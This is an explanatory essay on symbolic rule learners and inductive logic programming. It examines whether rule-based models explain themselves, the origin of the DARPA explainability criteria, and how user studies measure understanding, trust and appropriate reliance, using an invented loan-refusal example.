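# Do symbolic rule learners explain themselves, and what makes an explanation usable?

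## What a rule learner produces and why it is said to explain itself

A symbolic rule learner is a machine learning system that produces if-then rules people can read. For example, a rule learner trained on a bank's past loan decisions might produce the rule "refuse applicants with a low income and high debts". Most machine learning systems turn examples into numbers instead. A neural network trained on the same decisions would produce a large table of weights, from which nobody can read off the reason for a decision. Research on learning such rules goes back to the 1970s, as *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) recounts, and its uses include drug design, criminal justice and law.

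Advocates of rule learners often call them self-explanatory, meaning that the form of the model explains its decisions without a second model. Much of this is right, but the claim combines a point of logic with a guess about readers, and the two need different evidence.

### Facts, rules and the learning task

Inductive logic programming (ILP), which Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, is the branch of rule learning that uses logic most fully. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, introduce it with a family. The expression parent(i, a) is a fact: person i is a parent of person a. The word "parent" is a predicate, a name for a property or relation that either holds or fails to hold of whatever stands in the brackets. Small letters name particular people, and capitals are variables that can stand for anyone.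 A rule combines predicates:

```
grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and", so X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. Given parent(i, a) and parent(a, b), the rule implies that i is a grandparent of b.

An ILP system works in the opposite direction, from cases to the rule. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has seven pairs of people who are grandparent and grandchild, eight pairs who are not, and eight facts about who is whose father or mother. Those family facts are the background knowledge, meaning the facts and definitions that the learner has before it sees any examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, state the task formally. Given background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, find a set of rules H such that

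```
B ∪ H ⊨ e   for every e in E⁺   (H is complete)
B ∪ H ⊭ e   for every e in E⁻   (H is consistent)
```

The sign ⊨ means "entails", so if everything on the left is true, the right side must also be true. H is the learned theory, the whole set of rules the learner outputs.

If H were "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of someone who is the father of Y", it would be incomplete, because it yields only two of the seven true pairs in the family above. "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Y" would be inconsistent, because it makes a the grandparent of a's own child b, which is one of the negative examples. Some systems reach a better rule by starting with a very general one and adding conditions until it covers no negative examples. Others start from single examples and generalise. Either way, the space of possible theories is infinite unless somebody restricts it, for instance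 by capping the number of variables in a rule.

Real data contain errors, and often no theory of reasonable size meets both conditions. Most systems therefore look for a theory that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible, so a learned theory can be wrong about some of its training examples. Aleph, a widely used system, by default scores a theory by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones.

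The choice of background knowledge also has a large effect on the rules a reader sees. The dataset in Zhang and colleagues' review has predicates for fathers and mothers but not for parents. A complete theory therefore needs four rules, one each for father's father, father's mother, mother's father and mother's mother, because the seven true pairs include all four cases. If the background also defines "parent", one rule is enough. Domain experts have usually written such definitions by hand, and *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) reports that over-reliance on these hand-written definitions is a common criticism of ILP. Some newer systems can invent missing predicates, but one of them, Metagol, gives them names like "inv1", so a person has to work out what they mean from their definitions. Part of the readability credited to the learner therefore comes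 from whoever chose the vocabulary.

### Trees, lists, sets and programs

ILP is one of several ways to learn rules, and the models differ in how their rules fit together. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines the simpler kinds. A decision tree has a test at every branching point and a prediction at every leaf, so each case follows one path through the tree. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then-else statements, in which the first rule that fits the case determines the prediction. A rule set has no order, and its prediction is positive if at least one rule fits and negative otherwise. ILP's first-order logic programs add variables and relations between things, as in the grandparent rule, and their rules can refer to one another or to themselves.

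Anyone can turn a tree into a rule set by writing each path as a rule. Turning a rule set into a tree is harder. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) points out that a tree of limited depth cannot represent every rule set whose rules are as short as its paths.

The order of the rules in a rule list also matters for explanation, whereas each rule in a rule set can be read on its own. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) gives a small medical rule list in which blood sugar above 180 means high risk, otherwise a body mass index above 30 means medium risk, and so on. The body mass rule applies only when blood sugar is not above 180, so a doctor who tells a patient "medium risk, because your body mass index is above 30" leaves out part of the reason.

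### Ana's refusal

Take an invented lender whose rule learner has produced a theory of two rules:

```
refuse(X) ← low_income(X), high_debts(X)
refuse(X) ← missed_payment(X), not guarantor(X)
```

We can call them the income rule and the payment rule. They form a rule set, and either one is enough for a refusal. The predicate guarantor(X) means that someone has promised to repay X's loan if X does not. Ana applies for a loan. The lender's records show that she has a low income, high debts and a missed payment, and they contain nothing about a guarantor. She meets all the conditions of both rules.

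For each rule the system can print a trace, the record of which rules and facts led to one conclusion:

```
refuse(ana)                    by the income rule, X = ana
    low_income(ana)            fact
    high_debts(ana)            fact

refuse(ana)                    by the payment rule, X = ana
    missed_payment(ana)        fact
    not guarantor(ana)         no proof of guarantor(ana)
```

The "not" in the last line usually means negation as failure in logic programming, which treats a statement as false if the system cannot prove it true. Suppose Ana's brother signed a guarantee last week but a clerk has not yet entered it. The second trace would still show exactly how the system reached its refusal, but it would be wrong that Ana has no guarantee.

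### Rules as the model, rules about a model

This system can be called self-explanatory because the two rules are the entire model. An auditor can read them before they are applied to anyone and object, for example, that they leave out savings. Every refusal also comes with a derivation that a clerk could check by hand. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) treats the learned rules, possibly with a proof trace, as an explanation of the examples given the background knowledge. In the lender's case, the rules explain the pattern in past decisions, and the trace explains the decision about Ana.

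Zhang and colleagues hold that ILP is transparent and comprehensible because people can inspect the theories it learns. Cropper and Dumančić go further, claiming that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. In support, they cite work on whether learned rules improve people's own performance, a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. But in one of their own examples, an ILP system called Golem learned rules for when one drug is more active than another. According to one rule, drug A is more active than drug B if B has no substituents (attached groups of atoms) at positions 4 and 5, B's substituent at position 3 has a flexibility above 6, and A's substituent at position 3 has a polarisability of 1, a hydrogen-donor value of 0 and less flexibility than B's. A medicinal chemist can work with this rule, but most people cannot, even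 though its logic is clear.

The usual alternative is to keep an opaque model and explain it with a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against this practice. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) begins by arguing that a surrogate that matched the original completely could replace it, so any surrogate worth having alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell which group their case is in.

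Even a surrogate that matches the original model on nearly every output may not explain it, because the surrogate can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-offending. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

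Rudin proposes building models that "provide their own explanations". For the COMPAS task, she offers a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20; else if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; else if the person has more than three priors; and otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet the two have similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County. This comparison is weaker evidence about complex models than it seems because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

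Rudin's general argument rests on what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy on some data is close to the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin sees this as a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, but concedes that finding them can take a lot of computation and expert time. Rudin and colleagues later wrote that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

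For rule models, the evidence since then is mixed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites strong recent evidence against the trade-off, but it comes mainly from generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each variable and contain no if-then rules. *XNNTab* (2025) compares single decision trees with XGBoost, which combines many trees, on seven datasets. The single trees had a lower macro F1 score (where 1 is perfect) on all seven, from 0.735 against 0.750 on one dataset to 0.448 against 0.638 on another. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports accuracy gains of a few percentage points from algorithms that search for the best possible tree instead of building one step by step, as is usual. Gains of that size might close the smallest of those gaps but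 probably not the largest, and Vidal and Ferry judge that single trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks. Rudin's advice therefore looks sound where a short rule model predicts about as well as anything else, which people have to check case by case.

Her distinction also applies to rules, which can themselves be surrogates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses ILP to learn rules that approximate the behaviour of agents trained by trial and error. It therefore needs a measure, called the activation rate, of how well the rules match what an agent actually does. Ana's lender needs no such measure, because its rules make the decision. The two sets of rules could look identical on paper, so whether rules are self-explanatory depends on what they do in the system and can't be judged from the notation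 alone.

### What "interpretable" covers

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warns that researchers use "interpretability" for several different properties. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether we can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Lipton treats post-hoc explanations separately from transparency, because they may tell a user something useful without showing how the model works.

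The lender's theory does well on simulatability, since anyone can apply its two rules in their head. Its decomposability depends on information outside the rules, such as how large debts must be to count as "high". Algorithmic transparency is a separate concern. Rudin grants that when many different models fit the data about equally well, a small change to the data may produce a completely different one, so the lender might retrain next month and refuse Ana on other grounds.

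Lipton concludes that neither rule-based systems, decision trees nor linear models are intrinsically interpretable. An unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. But he adds that the total number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path that any one case follows. The same is true of rules, which helps the argument for rule learners. If the lender's theory had four thousand rules, nobody could hold it in mind, but Ana's trace might still be three lines long. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore specify whether they mean the whole model or its individual decisions.

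For a person in Ana's position, the claim that the system explains itself comes down to three separate questions.

Her traces are true of the model because they show how the system derived the refusal, though a true trace can still include conditions that the refusal did not need. A surrogate's explanation of an opaque model might be false without any sign that it is.

It takes experiments with people to find out whether they understand an explanation and how often they misread it, because this can't be deduced by logic. Ana, for example, may follow the income rule at once but misread "not guarantor" as a finding that she has no guarantor, when it means only that the lender has no proof of one.

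*Can the person do something with it?* Sometimes a person only needs to judge whether to trust the model. Rudin and colleagues point out that an interpretable model may lead people to distrust it as easily as to trust it, because it lets them decide for themselves. To contest a decision, a person needs more. Lipton argues that the explanation must then rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and must offer a way to change the decision when someone does. "Low income" is such a claim, and Ana could dispute it with her payslips, but even if she succeeded, she would still be refused under the payment rule.

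## The three criteria credited to DARPA

Zhang and colleagues list three criteria for explainable AI: prediction accuracy, decision understanding (or trust) and traceability. They credit the list to DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, which funded a four-year programme on explainable AI. Under these criteria, a system should do its task and explain why it reached each decision.

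The criteria are a reasonable starting point for judging rule learners, but the list probably isn't DARPA's. DARPA also means something quite different by "prediction accuracy" than Zhang and colleagues do. A rule learner automatically meets this criterion in one sense but may fail it badly in the other.

### What the three terms mean

Zhang and colleagues use "prediction accuracy" to mean explaining how a system derives specific conclusions. The term usually means how often a model's predictions are correct, and they use it that way when they test ILP systems later in their review. They say decision understanding involves fostering trust in the mechanisms and processes behind decisions. Traceability involves inspecting a system's actions and their causes and effects, so that people can reason better about the evidence and intervene in what the system does.

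The same three terms appear in IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023), an introductory web page, with different definitions:

| Term | Zhang and colleagues | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Explaining how the system derives a specific conclusion | Comparing the system's output with the results in its training data |
| Decision understanding | Fostering trust in the mechanisms behind decisions | Teaching the people who work with the AI how and why it makes decisions |
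| Traceability | Inspecting actions and their causes and effects, and intervening where needed | Limiting how the system can make decisions, for instance by narrowing the scope of its rules and features |

IBM's definition of prediction accuracy is closer to the usual one, although a model can do well on its training data and badly on new cases. But IBM, too, mixes accuracy with explanation, because it names LIME as the most popular technique for determining accuracy. LIME fits a surrogate model around a single prediction to explain it, and does not measure how often predictions are right.

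### Where the list comes from

Zhang and colleagues cite Gunning and Aha's 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. David Gunning managed the programme, so he would be a good authority for DARPA's criteria. But he and Aha don't use the three criteria when they describe the programme's aims or its plan for evaluating systems.

DARPA's earlier documents don't support the attribution either. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency's call for applications from research teams, has a different set of measures. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mentions prediction accuracy, but as another name for "learning performance", which the programme wanted to keep high while making models more explainable.

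IBM's page could easily lead a quick reader to credit the three terms to DARPA. Directly after introducing them, IBM reproduces a sentence about "future warfighters" that comes from DARPA's programme page, and credits that sentence to DARPA in a footnote. There is no proof that anyone made this mistake. Zhang and colleagues' review dates from 2021 and IBM's page from March 2023, and their definitions differ so much that neither looks like a copy of the other. Both may have taken the terms from an older source, but the list's origin is unknown.

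### What DARPA wanted to measure

DARPA wanted people who depend on AI systems to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. One of its examples is an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate. The analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue, and needs to know why the software made them.

Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. As Gunning and Aha describe the plan, each team would measure the performance of its learned model and, separately, the effectiveness of its explanations. They discuss five measures of effectiveness:

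- **Goodness:** does the explanation meet criteria that researchers set in advance?
- **Satisfaction:** do users find it clear and useful?
- **Mental model:** how accurate is the user's understanding of the system, including what it will do next?
- **Task performance:** do users do their own work better with it?
- **Appropriate trust and reliance:** do users follow the system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong?

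The 2016 framework also measures correctability, which covers whether users can identify and correct the system's errors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective applicants, marks it as "extra credit". DARPA warned applicants that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

Gunning and Aha insist that researchers have to assess explanations by how much they help users, though they grant that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient. By that standard, nobody can call a model explainable just because it consists of rules. The rules might make good explanations likely, but researchers would still have to test whether those explanations help users.

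Zhang and colleagues' criteria only partly overlap with these measures. Decision understanding roughly combines the mental model with trust, and the part of traceability about intervening is close to correctability. Prediction accuracy in its usual sense is part of model performance, which DARPA kept separate. NIST, the US standards agency, also lists accuracy and explainability as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

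### The supposed trade-off with accuracy

DARPA treated accuracy as something developers might have to give up to get explainability. Its 2016 call describes an "inherent tension" between the two. According to the call, deep learning often predicts best but is the hardest to explain, while decision trees are the easiest to explain but less accurate. Gunning's slides show this as a graph of prediction accuracy against explainability. Prediction accuracy is therefore an odd candidate for one of DARPA's criteria of explainability.

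The claim is directly relevant to rule learners because the call includes a method for learning rule lists among the techniques it describes as inherently more explainable, "even if their performance is less than optimal".

The graph is weak evidence for the claim. DARPA labelled it "notional", meaning it illustrates an idea and plots no measurements. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension. Still, the graph helped spread the idea. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies explanation, cites Gunning when he writes that many people talk of such a trade-off. Miller leaves open whether someone will find models that are both accurate and easy to understand.

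In the best-known reply, Rudin argues that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off. But the comparisons of single trees with XGBoost described earlier show a real gap can exist on particular datasets.

Matt Turek, a DARPA programme manager, gave a different kind of reply in his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. They describe Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, for neural networks that classify images. An algorithm originally designed for explanation finds the parts of the image that the network relied on, and Guided Zoom compares this evidence with the evidence from training. If the two don't match, it can correct the network's first answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

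So work on explanation can make a model more accurate, which disproves the claim that adding explanations always reduces accuracy. But the model in Guided Zoom was still an opaque neural network, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by replacing the network with something people can read. Someone choosing a rule learner needs to know this. To find out, Ana's lender, for instance, would have to train an opaque model on the same loan records and compare its accuracy with that of the two rules.

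### The criteria applied to Ana's refusal

The lender's system meets Zhang and colleagues' definition of prediction accuracy by its form alone, because it can print a trace for any applicant it refuses.

To test accuracy in the usual sense, the lender could set aside some of its past applications, learn rules from the rest and count how often the rules give the recorded decision on the ones it set aside. A high score would show that the rules agree with the lender's former staff, but not that the staff were right. The lender's records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, because it never lent them the money.

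Zhang and colleagues' own experiments show that a system can express what it learns as logical rules and still fail at a small task. They gave five such ILP systems four small tasks with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a system that learned nothing useful would score 50%. Popper scored 100% on all four. Aleph scored 100% on two but only 50% on recognising even numbers and on finding the members of a list. Metagol sometimes failed to find valid rules for even numbers when the range of numbers in the examples changed from ten to twenty.

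Decision understanding also needs to be tested, this time with people, and the result can depend on whether the test measures understanding or trust. Suppose a loan officer remembers that Ana's brother signed a guarantee last week. She reads "no proof of guarantor(ana)" in the second trace, realises that the record is out of date and stops trusting that trace. She has understood the explanation, but it has succeeded only if the aim is appropriate trust, as DARPA put it, rather than to foster trust, as Zhang and colleagues put it.

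DARPA's version is better, since a lender could foster trust with a friendly tone and a well-designed screen. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to record trust, from a yes-or-no judgement to a continuous scale, but none of them can show whether a system deserves that trust.

People can also benefit from explanations even if they don't like the system that gives them. In a controlled study from the National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI system gave them more explainable recommendations. Yet participants who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. A researcher who asked only about attitudes could have missed the gain in accuracy.

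Traceability comes partly from the form of the rules, because an auditor can inspect every condition that led to Ana's refusal. Causes and effects are harder to identify. A single trace shows one way to reach a conclusion, but either rule is enough to refuse Ana, so finding out which changes would have prevented the refusal takes further analysis.

The other part of traceability, the power to step in, depends on the lender as much as on the model. If a clerk enters the brother's guarantee, the payment rule no longer applies, and anyone can see why. But however readable the rules are, Ana can use this power only if the lender lets clerks correct records and she can reach one.

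### Why traces disappointed users before

According to Gunning and Aha, early AI systems were mostly logical and symbolic and could produce a trace of their inference steps, which became the basis for explanations. Developers put substantial work into improving these explanations, but Gunning and Aha judge that the systems "fell short of user needs for comprehension", since a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. They also judge that the systems were too brittle for real-world complexity.

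This is a serious objection to the idea that rules explain themselves, and it comes from people who wanted explainable systems to succeed. However, Gunning and Aha make it only as a remark in an introduction and cite no experiment for it. In its 2016 call, DARPA had criticised the same early systems for high cost and brittleness, but had not mentioned any failure to meet users' needs.

People wrote most of the rules in early systems such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. Learning rules from data can save some of that labour, which addresses part of the older complaint. But a trace looks the same to its reader whether a person or an algorithm wrote the rule. If users of the old systems needed more than a trace, users of rule learners probably do too.

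Clancey (2019) argued that whether a model counts as explainable depends on what its user is doing, and that the first phase of DARPA's research had not considered this. He wanted researchers to design explanations as part of a whole work system, including people's roles and the setting. An auditor at Ana's lender might want all the rules, while a clerk on the phone with her might need one sentence.

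Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend different explanations for developers, experts in the field and lay users. For lay users, they suggest offering several counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the output to change, so that people can choose the one most relevant to them. Miller defines a decision as explainable if someone can understand why it was made and how to change the inputs to get a different answer, but Ana's traces show her only why it was made.

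### What the programme learned

The programme ended in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed its successes, failures and lessons. Turek, one of the paper's four authors, summarises the lessons from the programme's user studies in his slides. About 12,700 people took part in the studies, roughly 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance through an online marketplace for small tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900.

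Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to make a difference. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. This fits the example of the guarantee, where the trace is most useful to an officer who can spot the outdated record.

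Explanations could also make people perform worse, because interpreting them took mental effort. This matters particularly for rule learners. Ana's two rules are easy to take in, but a trace with forty conditions would be just as faithful to the model and might leave a clerk worse off than no explanation would. Turek adds that measures can change over time, so a single session with new users may be a poor guide to how they will use a system after months of practice.

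Turek describes a case in which researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing radiologists selected examples of what it had learned. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had a good mental model of the algorithm, but they would need more than that to know when to overrule it.

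These lessons are useful, but Turek lists them without effect sizes. His examples also come mainly from image classification and self-driving cars, so it is uncertain how far the lessons apply to people reading logical rules.

The last lesson is that people trusted a system significantly more when they could give it advice than when they only received explanations from it. In the Berkeley team's work on self-driving cars, users gave advice as written rules, which added knowledge that the learning algorithm had missed and made the cars safer. A rule learner seems well suited to this, since its model already consists of rules. An officer at Ana's lender could propose a rule that sends an application to a person whenever a guarantee is waiting to be entered. The lender would then have to check how the new rule affects everyone else's applications.

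## How explanations are tested with users

Suppose Ana's lender wants to know whether printed traces help the loan officers who review its system's decisions. It has to decide whom to test, what tasks to give them, which versions of the system to compare and what to count as success, and these choices can change the answer. Asking people how much they like or trust an explanation is the easiest measure, but it can favour the version that leaves them worse at catching the system's mistakes.

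### Who takes part

Zhang and colleagues take their division of users into developers, domain experts and lay users from Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), whose *Can we do better explanations?* also matches each group with a way of testing:

| Users | Proposed explanation | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and AI researchers | Inspection of the model, and simulation with simpler stand-in models | Completeness tests that cover different scenarios |
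| Domain experts, such as lawyers or physicists | Conversations in natural language or interactive visualisations, in the terms of their field | Tests of comprehension and performance, and a survey of trust |
| Lay users, who receive the decisions | Several counterfactual explanations to choose from | Satisfaction questionnaires |

Ribera and Lapedriza's example of a lay user is someone who has applied for a loan and been approved or rejected. Ana is therefore a lay user, and the loan officers are domain experts.

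The tests are the weakest part of the scheme, and Zhang and colleagues leave them out. Officers would have to show that they understand an explanation, but Ana would only have to say that she is satisfied with hers. She is probably the person least able to spot a pleasant but misleading explanation. The lender could easily test her comprehension too, for example by asking whether "no proof of guarantor(ana)" means that she has no guarantor.

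Researchers usually test lay people in place of other users. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty of the studies recruited lay users or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The average study had about 309 participants, and most lenders could not spare nearly that many loan officers. In half of the studies, the researchers acknowledge the limits of recruiting lay people for tasks outside their expertise or in which they have little at stake.

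### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the most widely used classification of these tests. It has three levels, ordered from most to least resource-intensive.

In application-grounded evaluation, a system's intended users do their real work with it. For example, doctors diagnose patients or loan officers review applications. Researchers check whether the explanations help these users find errors or discriminate less. This gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on the task it was built for.

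Human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the real task but simplifies it so that lay people can take part. Researchers might show participants two explanations and ask which is better, or ask them to predict what the model will do. These experiments suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can understand when they are short of time.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal property that they believe makes a model easier to understand, such as a small number of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this mainly where earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters. Otherwise the argument is circular, because a researcher declares that rule lists are interpretable, builds an algorithm that finds better rule lists, and reports progress on interpretability. Language models could also replace human participants,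 but in an experiment on learning, discussed later, language-model judges failed to predict what people learned.

### Which versions to compare

Gunning and Aha set out four conditions for the experiments in DARPA's programme. At Ana's lender they might look like this:

- No explanation: the rule learner decides, and the officer sees only "refuse".
- Full explanation: the officer also sees the complete trace.
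- Partial explanation: the officer sees a trace with something missing, such as the line about the guarantor.
- Control: an up-to-date opaque model makes the recommendation and explains nothing.

Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the traces, because the model is the same in both. The partial version helps identify which part of a trace is useful. If officers spot just as many outdated records without the guarantor line, that line isn't helping them do so.

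The comparison includes the opaque model because there may be a trade-off between explanation and accuracy. Officers might do better with traces than without them, but better still with an opaque model that is right more often.

DARPA's design has no condition in which people work alone, so it can't show whether the AI's advice helps them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) included one in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, a set of experiments on judging the fat content of meals. Participants without AI got 46% of the questions right, compared with 68% for those who received recommendations without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing a system's explanations with ones written by people. An officer might learn more from a colleague's one-sentence explanation than from a flawless trace.

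Researchers also have to decide whether each participant sees one version or several. If everyone sees every version, differences between people matter less, but participants may improve with practice or get bored. Buçinca and colleagues showed the same people two kinds of explanation, so they varied which came first. They also asked questions such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 17 of the 200 people in one experiment and 11 of the 113 in another based on the answers.

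### Asking people what they think

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known satisfaction questionnaire. The questionnaire measures the degree to which users *feel* they understand a system after working with it, whereas independent judges use a checklist to assess how good an explanation is.

*Features of Explainability* (2022) lists the eight statements as shown to its participants, with wording adapted to an app. One is "From the explanation, I understand how the app works." Others concern whether the explanation is detailed enough, seems complete and is useful for the person's goals. Participants typically rate their agreement on a five-point scale, and researchers combine the ratings.

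To test the questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainability researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped a statement that many found confusing, which was about irrelevant details. Then eight volunteers used the questionnaire to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

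Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence is weak. They deliberately made the bad explanations sparse and put irrelevant details and mistakes in them. The test suggests that people notice crude faults, but it can't show whether they would notice one false line in an otherwise convincing explanation, the kind of fault that could hurt Ana.

Trust questionnaires work in much the same way, and with some of their statements, users score higher for trusting a system too much. The trust scale in *Features of Explainability*, also from Hoffman and colleagues, includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Nobody should agree with this about a system that makes mistakes, but agreeing raises the score. Agreeing with "I am wary of the app" lowers it, even if the user has good reason to be wary. Distrust may also be more than the absence of trust. *Uncertainty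 Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) measured the two separately and found a correlation of −0.6, where −1 would mean they are exact opposites.

Zhang and colleagues describe three scales for recording trust, which they credit to Yilmaz and Liu. The scales are binary (yes or no), quantised and continuous. The quantised scale adds a middle ground, with a threshold below which a lack of trust becomes distrust. The choice of scale depends on how much the user cares about the problem, how well they can process information, how familiar they are with the field and whether standards exist to judge the model against. People low on all four get the binary scale, and people high on all four get the continuous one. It is unclear which scale Ana should get, because she cares a great deal about her loan but knows little about lending.

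People's reports are only a rough guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system. If the lender's officers started checking payslips against the traces, a trust survey might make this look like a failure.

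### Asking people to predict the system

A simulation task tests understanding more directly. The participant sees an explanation and a new case, and has to predict the model's output. For the lender's two rules, a question might be:

*Ben has a low income, small debts, a missed payment and a guarantor on record. Will the system refuse him?*

It won't, because the income rule requires high debts and the payment rule doesn't apply to people with a guarantor. The question is about the system, not whether Ben would repay the loan. Someone who answers from a general sense that Ben looks risky will get it wrong.

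In a counterfactual question, the participant sees a case and the model's decision, and has to say what would change the decision. If researchers ask what would get Ana accepted, "lower debts" is wrong, because the payment rule would still refuse her. A right answer has to stop both rules from applying, for example with lower debts and a recorded guarantor. This makes the question harder than Ben's and probably a better test for anyone who has to advise applicants.

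Both kinds of question have right answers, so researchers can score them without relying on people's ratings of their own understanding. But an officer who predicts the system's output perfectly may still not know when to overrule it, like the radiologists in DARPA's programme.

### Measuring decisions and reliance

The obvious measure of task performance is how often people make the right decision. In the meals study, participants answered questions such as whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on a plate, and Buçinca and colleagues counted the correct answers. Loan decisions are harder to score because the lender can use only past loans that it granted.

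Accuracy alone doesn't show how people used the advice. An officer who always follows a good system will score well without any judgement at all. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide twice: once alone, and again after seeing the AI's advice. They then calculate two rates:

```
relative AI reliance   =  wrong first answers corrected after right advice
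                          ------------------------------------------------
                          all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance =  right first answers kept despite wrong advice
                          ------------------------------------------------
                          all right first answers that met wrong advice
```

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. Cases where the person's first answer matches the advice don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on themselves.

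Here is an invented example. The lender's officers make 200 decisions on old loans, each with only two possible answers:

| First answer | Advice | Number of decisions | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/40, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is 15/20, or 75%. The officers were right on 140 of the 200 decisions (70%) when they worked alone and on 159 (79.5%) after advice.

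An older way of measuring reliance counts every case in which people end up agreeing with correct advice. By that measure, the officers followed correct advice 90% of the time (144 of 160 cases), but in 120 of those 144 cases they had already reached the same answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that ten use this older measure and ten use Schemmer and colleagues' rates, so a reader has to check which measure a claim about "appropriate reliance" is based on.

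Schemmer and colleagues also set a demanding standard, calling reliance appropriate only when people and AI together outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. The officers in the example just miss it, because they got 159 decisions right with the AI's advice and the advice alone was right on 160.

Now suppose traces raise AI reliance from 60% to 70% and lower self-reliance from 75% to 60%. The officers correct 28 of their mistakes instead of 24, but keep only 12 of their right answers instead of 15. The traces have made them more willing to follow advice, with no sign that they are better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would miss this and see a small success, because the officers make one more correct decision overall.

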